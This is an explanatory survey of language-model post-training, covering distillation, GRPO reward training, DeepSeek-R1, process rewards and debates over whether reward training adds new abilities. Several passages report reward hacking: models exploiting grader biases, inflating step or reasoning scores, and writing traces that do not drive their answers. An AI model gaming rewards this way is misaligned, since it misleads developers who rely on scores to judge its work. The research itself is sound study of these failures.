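*Transcendence* (2024), by Edwin Zhang, Vincent Zhu and colleagues, tested the idea on chess. The researchers trained models on online games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. At a temperature near zero, the first two models played at around 1,500, well above anyone whose games they had copied. The third did not exceed its 1,500 limit, which the researchers put down to a lack of diversity in its data. The gain requires demonstrators who make different mistakes, and enough of them must get each decision right for the right choice to win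 the vote.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on replies from ChatGPT, a far stronger model. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and skill, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied replies covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its ability. Starting from a better base model helped more than collecting more replies.

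Those were ordinary chatbot replies, which mostly leave out the steps behind an answer. Training on long reasoning traces has worked much better. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on 17,000 traces, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose by 40 points to 56.7%. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the model already had most of the knowledge and learned from the traces how to use it. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' advice to start from a better base model.

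The same study found that the traces don't need to be correct. Training only on traces that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by just 3.2%, while shuffling or deleting steps did serious harm. Yu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Chandra and colleagues (2025) that traces reworded by a language model, even ones containing errors, could teach better than traces constructed by hand. It seems that models mainly learn how a long trace is organised, such as when to check a result or try another approach, and a wrong sum leaves most of that organisation intact.

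This tolerance has limits. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models in artificial worlds where an agent makes items by combining others. Mixing poor action sequences into the training data severely damaged planning over long tasks. Each action in these worlds changes what the agent can do next, so copying a bad decision does more harm than copying a wrong sum in a trace. These models were also trained from scratch, whereas Li and colleagues' model already knew a good deal of mathematics.

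### Letting the teacher mark the student's own work

DAgger needs an expert who can comment on every situation the learner gets into. For language models, a stronger model can do this cheaply. On-policy distillation works as follows:

1. The student model attempts a problem in its own words.
2. At every position, the teacher model reads the student's text so far and assigns probabilities to the next token. The teacher writes nothing itself.
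3. A loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. An update reduces the loss, and the student makes new attempts.

The usual loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v. If the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the loss at that position is 0.31, and it falls to 0.04 if the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2. The loss is largest when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher gives a very low one, so training mostly removes bad continuations.

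The student gets feedback on every token, whereas reward training gives one score per attempt. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) cites a report by the Qwen team at Alibaba that the method reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computing power of reinforcement learning. That figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage if it excludes the computing power used to train the teacher.

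In 2026, developers used the method to merge specialist models. Upstage trained twelve specialists in skills such as mathematics, search, office work and safety. It sent each problem to the specialist suited to it. The student made one attempt per problem and received no reward for correct answers. Upstage deliberately gave up the chance of surpassing the teachers because it wanted to match twelve models that were already strong.

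Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) allows a direct comparison. The company trained one expert for reasoning and working with tools and another, called the alignment expert, for helpfulness, safety and conversation. It then fine-tuned a student on examples from both and finished with on-policy distillation, using 4,096 attempts per step. Some of the scores were:

| Test | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Merged model |
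|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long programming tasks) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service with tools) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |

The student kept nearly all of both teachers' abilities, which fine-tuning alone had not achieved. Where it outperformed a teacher, the result is harder to interpret because it had learned from both. Reflection AI also checked whether the student had merely learned to switch between two personalities depending on how a prompt looked. Placing hard reasoning problems inside casual conversations caused no significant drop in performance. But models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, so the agentic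 teacher's habits were hard to override.

### Where on-policy distillation fails

The method has trouble with the problems where a student most needs help. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on competition problems they were currently failing, and accuracy fell in all eight set-ups. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when training was not concentrated on failures. DAgger assumes an expert who can recover from mistakes, but a language model teacher predicts text. Given a solution that has already gone wrong, it may assign a higher probability to continuing the error than to correcting it.

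In an extreme case, the student gets stuck repeating a phrase, and the teacher, given the same text, may also predict that the phrase will come next. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports that the loss then drops to almost zero even though the attempt is worthless.

A stronger teacher isn't always better. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable of several teachers failed to improve a student with 1.7 billion weights. Success depended on whether the teacher's token scores distinguished the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) used a toy navigation task and varied the angle between the teacher's and student's destinations. The student learned well at angles up to 45 degrees, but at 60 degrees and above, the later parts of its path tended to enter regions where the teacher's feedback was unreliable.

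Many of the remedies keep the student's attempts close to text that is familiar to the teacher. *Pass the Baton* (2026) lists cutting attempts short, having the teacher rewrite them, and mixing tokens from both models. Other remedies make the loss more robust. Many systems compare the two models only on the token the student wrote. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) improved performance by 19.8% with a set of changes that included comparing the models on all the tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues that attempts collected once, from the initial student, often work better than fresh ones. If so, much of the benefit comes from using text like the student's own, and constant updating matters less than the DAgger argument implies.

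None of these remedies helps if the teacher's knowledge is too different from the student's. When Men and colleagues used a teacher that knew different procedures from the student, distillation damaged the student's existing knowledge and did not fully teach it the new procedures. Merging several teachers worked when their ways of planning were compatible, and the skills carried over to worlds outside the training. When the teachers' ways of planning conflicted completely, the student learned from the new teacher but forgot much of what it had learned earlier.

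## How does rewarding correct answers train reasoning?

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that is already good at the task. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only a way to check answers, usually with a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as

J(θ) = E[R(o, y)]

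where θ stands for the model's weights, o for an attempt sampled from the model, y for the known answer and R for the reward. The average E runs over problems and attempts, so with rewards of 1 and 0, J is simply the model's pass@1 on the training problems.

The reward is a single number that doesn't specify how the weights should change, but a standard identity gives the gradient of the expected reward J. This gradient is the average of R × ∇ log π(o | x), where R is the reward and π(o | x) is the probability that the model writes attempt o on problem x. Each update therefore moves the weights in the direction that makes the attempt more likely, scaled by its reward. Subtracting a baseline from R, such as the model's average reward on the problem, leaves the average gradient the same but makes estimates of it less noisy. Attempts that score below the baseline then become less likely.

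Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, estimates the baseline from the attempts themselves:

1. Sample a group of attempts at the same problem.
2. Let the verifier give each attempt i a reward r_i.
3. Compute the advantage of each attempt, A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Give every token of attempt i the advantage A_i, and change the weights so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely.

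Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a correct attempt gets a larger advantage when correct attempts are rarer.

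If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight contains a success only 7.7% of the time. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO that drops groups that are all right or all wrong. Developers also try to choose problems that produce mixed groups.

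GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The token contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

to the objective, where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token in a correct attempt that started at a probability of 0.10 adds nothing more to the objective once it passes 0.12. A separate penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. DAPO removes this penalty and raises the upper limit.

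This is a crude way to assign credit. If a correct attempt of 5,000 tokens includes a pointless detour, the detour also gets +1.73. The method relies on averaging over many attempts, because harmful detours turn up more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains another network of similar size to predict the reward from a partly written attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that this is hard for long attempts, because the model may later revise what it has written. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so GRPO's advantage is mostly that it is simpler and needs less computation.

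### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Training a model on its own successful reasoning is older than GRPO. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave a model with 6 billion weights a few worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for each training question. They kept the attempts that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. The trained model scored 72.5% on multiple-choice common-sense questions, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times as large. The same model scored 12.5 points lower when trained to give answers without rationales.

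Zelikman and colleagues point out that this approximates the gradient above, with failed attempts multiplied by zero. Progress stops when the model solves no new problems. To get past this, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it reason backwards to a rationale, and trained on that rationale as if there had been no hint. This provides a training signal even when every unaided attempt fails, whereas GRPO provides none. But a correct answer is weak evidence of a good rationale, especially on five-option questions, where a blind guess is right a fifth of the time.

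*DeepSeekMath* compared the steps between STaR and GRPO on a model with 1.3 billion weights. Fine-tuning on successful attempts worked much better when the attempts came from the current model rather than the initial one. GRPO, which also makes failed attempts less likely, did better still.

DeepSeek then tried reward training on a far larger scale and without supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a base model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek prompted it to write its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to this format. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the training cost $202,000, not counting the base model.

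The model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its score with a majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7%. Its traces also grew much longer, and words associated with checking and reconsidering, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common.

R1-Zero is good evidence that reward training can work without a separate stage of copying solutions, but not that it can work without imitation. Its base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from, so it goes too far in presenting R1-Zero as discovering how to reason from incentives alone. Part of the gain also came from a longer token limit. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum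 length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the length of the traces jumped.

### What supervised fine-tuning repaired

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its rewards didn't cover. To make DeepSeek-R1, the company went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct traces, which people and a language model had rewritten in a more natural style. Reinforcement learning followed. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model again, this time on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems with correct solutions, mostly generated by the model from the first round of reinforcement learning. A final round of reinforcement learning used both exact checks and model graders. The scores at each stage, in per cent, were:

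| Test | R1-Zero | Small SFT | First RL | Large SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

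The small fine-tuning stage greatly improved how well the model followed instructions. The fine-tuned model scored 59.0 on AIME, compared with 77.9 for R1-Zero, but it did not start from R1-Zero's weights, so the gap is not a loss caused by fine-tuning. A few thousand rewritten traces were enough to give it much of R1-Zero's ability. The final model was much more useful as an assistant, but it still scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and on graduate science questions.

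Fine-tuning did not eliminate the language mixing. In a test with a smaller model trained on the same kind of examples, mixing got steadily worse during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek stopped this by adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language, but programming performance fell slightly.

### Kinds of feedback

Checking the final answer is only one way to reward a model. The main alternatives differ in how precisely they assign credit and in how easily they allow reward hacking, where a model gets high scores without doing what the developers wanted.

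| Feedback | How it assigns credit | What it costs | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward from an exact check | The same score for every token | Little per attempt, but every problem needs a known answer or tests | Guessing, or reaching the right answer by wrong steps |
| Process reward | A score for each step | Human labels for the steps, or many extra attempts | Writing steps that score well but don't help |
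| Written critique | An explanation of what went wrong, often with a verdict on each step | A long text from a capable model for each attempt | Making errors that sound convincing to the critic |
| Model grader | Usually one score for the whole answer | Data to train the grader, and a run of it for each attempt | Exploiting its biases, such as a preference for long answers |

Exact checks rarely misjudge an answer, but they restrict what a model can practise. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. Its 22,000 science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess earned the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists such false positives and the sparseness of the signal as the main weaknesses of outcome rewards.

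Model graders can reward work that has no single right answer. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of replies, after another model had compared each pair four times. It shuffled the order of the replies and kept their lengths similar to remove two known biases. Longer training against this grader still led to reward hacking, in which the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, and used no learned reward model for reasoning problems.

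A written critique contains more information than a score, but training may not use much of it. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a grader that writes a short rationale before its verdict on each step. If such a grader supplies the reward, the model learns only from the verdicts, and the rationale helps only if it makes them more accurate. To train on the information in the rationale, developers can add it to the prompt, have the model revise its solution, and fine-tune on the revision. This is similar to using hints in STaR and has the same risk of teaching an argument that the model could not have found unaided.

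### Do rewards for each step work better?

In the best-known experiment on process rewards, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) paid people to label steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and trained a process reward model to predict them. The model's score for a solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17.

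The researchers then sampled many solutions to each test problem and used a reward model to choose one. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems, well ahead of both majority voting and an outcome reward model, which was trained only on final answers. Its lead grew with the number of solutions sampled per problem. The process model also did best on 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 72.9% correct, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

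The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical data. They used the large process model in place of human labellers to save money. Process labels worked better than outcome labels at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than automatic answer checks, because the model could reject solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

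This is strong evidence that training on step labels makes models better at judging finished solutions. It doesn't show that rewarding steps makes models better at reasoning, because the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the rewards. Lightman and colleagues report that an earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that process and outcome supervision led to similar final performance on grade-school mathematics.

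*DeepSeekMath* used process rewards for training. It normalised the step scores within a group and gave each token the sum of the scores from its own step onwards. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, +1 and −2, their tokens get advantages of 0, −1 and −2, so the faulty last step is penalised most. This worked better than a single score at the end on both mathematics tests in the comparison. However, both versions used learned reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether process rewards beat an exact check of the answer. Summing the scores also makes reward hacking possible, since a model could increase its reward by adding easy, correct steps.

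Human labels are expensive and sometimes wrong. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong labels in OpenAI's data at about 20%. Much of the later work therefore tries to get step scores from final answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* describes one method, which samples several completions from each point in a solution and counts how many succeed. If six of eight completions succeed after the third step and only one after the fourth, the fourth is probably a mistake. A ten-step solution takes 80 extra completions. The method also gives a good score to a wrong step if the model usually recovers from it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) separates the kind of reward model from the kind of data because a model that scores steps need not have learned from step labels.

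*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the judge itself with an outcome reward. The judge writes its reasoning, labels each step of the solution and predicts whether the final answer is correct. The reward depends only on that prediction. Judges that spot faulty steps should predict outcomes better, so training should also improve their step labels. This argument assumes that the judge needs to examine the steps. If it can predict correctness from the answer alone, the reward does not encourage careful labeling.

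Training a model directly against a judge may be unwise even when the judge is better. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can exploit systematic errors in a process reward model without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises the same objection and proposes checking steps with programs that test whether each operation returns the right type of result. These checks are much harder to fool, but a step can pass them and still be wrong.

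### When accuracy rises but the reasoning doesn't matter

An outcome reward does not directly reward a model for using the steps it writes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) tested how much this matters with two measures.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives to its original answer. With T tokens in the full trace,

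CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.2 during the first half of the trace and 0.95 from then on, the divergence is 0.33 in the first half (with natural logarithms) and zero in the second, so CIR is about 0.17. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is below 0.01, because the model had practically decided before it began to reason.

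Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could follow the trace to an answer. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another language model to infer it, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two inferred answers agree and 0 if they differ. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing.

The researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights on 40 kinds of puzzle, using GRPO with eight attempts per problem. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. In an extreme case with a different model, the trace for a number puzzle shrank to the words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions in the prompt.

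This is probably because the models didn't need to reason on these tasks. Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models scored about 5 points higher on average than the ones that wrote traces. On tasks where either measure was high, the models that wrote traces scored 18 points higher.

A trace with a low CIR can still be useful, though. A model that finds the answer a fifth of the way through and spends the rest of the trace checking it would score only about 0.07 in the example above, even if the first part was essential. The comparison with models that answer immediately is therefore more convincing evidence.

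The problem also doesn't occur on every task. On the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, the same training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Outcome rewards seem to improve the written reasoning when the model can't get the answer without it. The models had at most 7 billion weights and could write only 1,024 tokens of reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models like DeepSeek-R1, which reason at much greater length about harder problems.

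Yu and colleagues propose two repairs. One is a little supervised fine-tuning before the reward training. They took eight tasks on which both measures had fallen close to zero and fine-tuned the model on traces from a stronger model, leaving out the final answers. The approximate results after reward training were:

| Example traces | CIR | SR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 | 0.3 |
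| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.5 or more |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.5 or more |

Imitation training on only two to eight examples raised SR to between 0.45 and 0.5. This suggests that reward training had failed partly because the model had rarely written a usable trace.

The other fix adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer, without expert traces. Rewarding either measure generally improved both and left final accuracy about the same. A model could inflate SR by repeating the question in its trace, so the researchers also removed paraphrases of the question before testing, and the gains remained. They report no equivalent check for CIR, which a model could raise by withholding an answer it already has. On tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right, the extra rewards didn't reliably raise accuracy, because they contain no information about how to solve the problem.

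## Does reward training create new abilities or strengthen existing ones?

Reward training could raise a model's accuracy by enabling it to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or by making it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem. If the base model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts, a trained model that solves it every time may only be repeating a kind of solution the base model already had.

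Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared reward-trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly using Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

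The researchers also followed a single training run. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

If reward training removes rare solutions, pass@128 (the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds) can fall sharply while pass@1 barely changes. For example, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@128 of about 92%. If training removes the kind of solution the model was finding, pass@128 on that problem falls to zero, but pass@1 drops by only two percentage points.

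The trained models solved very few problems that their starting models hadn't. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those. With distillation, however, a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its base model at every number of attempts, so it had apparently learned kinds of solution that the base model couldn't find.

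Yue and colleagues suspect that the size of the search space limits what reward training can discover. Programs that learned Go from scratch found strategies nobody had taught them, but a language model can write far more possible texts than Go has moves. The model earns rewards only because pre-training makes sensible attempts likely. Attempts that differ greatly from those mostly fail, and reward training then makes them rarer.

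The researchers' summary that base models consistently outperform reward-trained models at large k is stronger than their own figures support. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, three scored slightly above the base model's 69.1, and on an easier set of problems all six scored above the base model. The clear loss came with longer training. Part of that decline may come from repeating a small set of problems, since 450 steps at 128 problems each amount to about 29 passes through the same 2,000. The researchers leave open whether much larger training runs could surpass the base model.

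### What pass@k misses

Lucky guessing doesn't explain the result, though it is a real risk on the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per problem, and that many random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. They therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution to 5 of 6. Removing the AIME problems that were easy to guess did not change the pattern. On coding problems, a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

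Pass@k also doesn't measure reliability, which matters to anyone who gets only one answer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school problems that a small model got right only after a short period of reward training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but any single attempt succeeded only 23.5% of the time. Reward training clearly strengthened an existing ability here, and the improvement was useful. The paper also concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning itself.

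### How training loses rare solutions

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the shrinking coverage to groups of attempts that all fail, from which GRPO learns nothing. In theory, training that knew the exact average reward would always make correct solutions more likely. If the base model solves a problem with probability w, the trained model would solve it with probability

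w·e^β / (w·e^β + 1 − w)

where β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the base model. With w at 1% and β at 5, the result is 60%. Real training sees only a few attempts at a time. While a rare solution goes unsampled, updates from other problems change the same weights and make the model more committed to its usual approach. The rare solution may be practically gone before training ever rewards it.

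If so, the damage should be concentrated on problems that the base model solves rarely but not never. Zhou defines these as problems with a success rate of roughly 0.2% to 10%, and reports that GRPO lowered pass@256 on them by 39 points. The proposed fix is to sample eight attempts from the base model at each training problem. If all eight fail, training keeps the model close to the base model on that problem instead of rewarding its attempts. This removed the loss on the rare-success problems and raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on the whole test. The method preserves solutions the base model already had but can't add new ones.

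The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is shaky. Zhou's average scores for the base model and for GRPO on the main test are identical to those in Yue and colleagues' tables, so they can't count as an independent replication. Zhou also reports 654 lost problems among those with rare successes but only 201 overall, which is impossible if both counts refer to the same set. Finally, a general penalty for moving away from the original model lowered pass@128 in Yue and colleagues' experiment but raised pass@256 in Zhou's single run.

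### New abilities from more reliable steps

Other experiments found that reward training does extend what a model can solve. In 2025, Liu and colleagues trained for much longer than usual in a project called ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL outperformed the base model on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model was weak. The same paper reports that, after reward training in stages, a model completely solved a family of unfamiliar synthetic problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for curricula.

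Strengthening existing abilities could produce new ones, because errors compound over many steps. A model that gets each of five independent steps right 60% of the time gets all five right about 8% of the time. At 90% per step, it gets all five right about 59% of the time. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that reward training can therefore make long problems solvable just by making familiar steps more reliable.

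They tested this on four invented systems of algebra that pre-training could not have covered. In one, the model adds forward and backward journeys whose lengths are base-7 numbers written in letters. The researchers trained models with 3 to 12 billion weights on 12,800 single-operation problems and tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and these averaged about 60%. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

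Whether these problems were beyond the base model depends on how many attempts it gets. In the paper's example, a model that completes each of five steps 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, which the researchers treat as inability. Yet that model would have a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Training that raises the success rate on each step to 70% raises the overall rate to 17%. Wang and colleagues would call this a new ability, while Yue and colleagues would call it better sampling of an old one, so their disagreement may be more about terminology than about what training does.

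### Can reward training teach a model to combine skills?

A model may perform single steps reliably without knowing how to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using functions that change strings of letters. For example, if g doubles the last letter and f reverses the string, f(g(cat)) is "ttac". The model first learned the single functions by predicting text, without seeing any combinations. Reward training on single functions made it better at those but did not teach it to combine them. It learned to do so through reward training on simple combinations, and the skill carried over to longer ones. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided that the model already knew the single skills there. Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic results hold only on tasks where the base model already has a high pass@k.

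This result is probably compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that models improved on long problems after practising only single operations. Most of those models had been through instruction tuning and could probably already work through an expression one operation at a time. They needed to become more reliable at it, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model seems not to have routinely combined operations.

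Later work found that reward training alone often fails to teach models to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model could already solve each part of a chain of algebra problems. Reward training alone brought no improvement on the chains, but after the model was fine-tuned on some worked two-part chains, reward training extended its ability to chains of three to five parts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) had models apply four string functions in a row. Reward training alone stayed below 3% accuracy even after 80 million tokens. Training on worked combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reward training then raised it to about 50%, with half as many tokens in total. On a simpler set of functions, accuracy was 48% after the worked combinations and 61% after reward training.

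The results in mathematics are mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two separate skills often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Training on combined tasks seems more effective than training on single skills. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), it also improved the single skills, while training on single skills helped less with combinations.

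Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested reward training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. After training, their models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and write expressions with new shapes. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) first and still had difficulty with ones that nest to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)). Pass@k alone would not have revealed this order.

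### Practice at the edge of competence

Zhang and colleagues, who controlled all of their model's training data, tested how much the difficulty of practice matters. They pre-trained the model, which had 100 million weights, on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic stories with two to ten operations. They then gave it reward training on 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. The effects on pass@128 were:

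| Test problems | Base model with 128 attempts | Effect of reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all | No gain from any range |
| 11–14 operations | Solves some | Gains from practice at 11–14 |
| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | Gains from practice at 11–14 |

The largest gain, 42 percentage points, came from practice on problems slightly harder than those in pre-training, which the model still solved occasionally. Much easier problems left little to learn, and attempts at much harder ones almost never earned a reward. Guessing can't explain the gain, because an attempt counted as correct only if every step was right. But a good part of it might come from the model performing each step more reliably, which would fit Wang and colleagues' argument.

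These results support Zhang and colleagues' view that the two camps have studied different problems. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily, whereas most of the positive results come from tasks that it covers little or not at all. As a model improves, its edge of competence moves, so Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing new practice problems periodically.

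### What the base model needs first

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked how much a model must already know about a setting before reward training can help there. Pre-training included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in a second. Reward training then used problems of all lengths, drawn equally from both settings. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the model didn't learn to reason in it. At 1%, it could solve even 20-operation problems there, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. On the longer problems, many of its correct solutions had a different structure from those in the first setting, which suggests it was doing more than changing the names in old solutions.

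A model also needs useful habits. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two models with 3 billion weights identical reward training on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Even before training, Qwen more often did four things:

- verification, or checking a result
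- backtracking, or giving up an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

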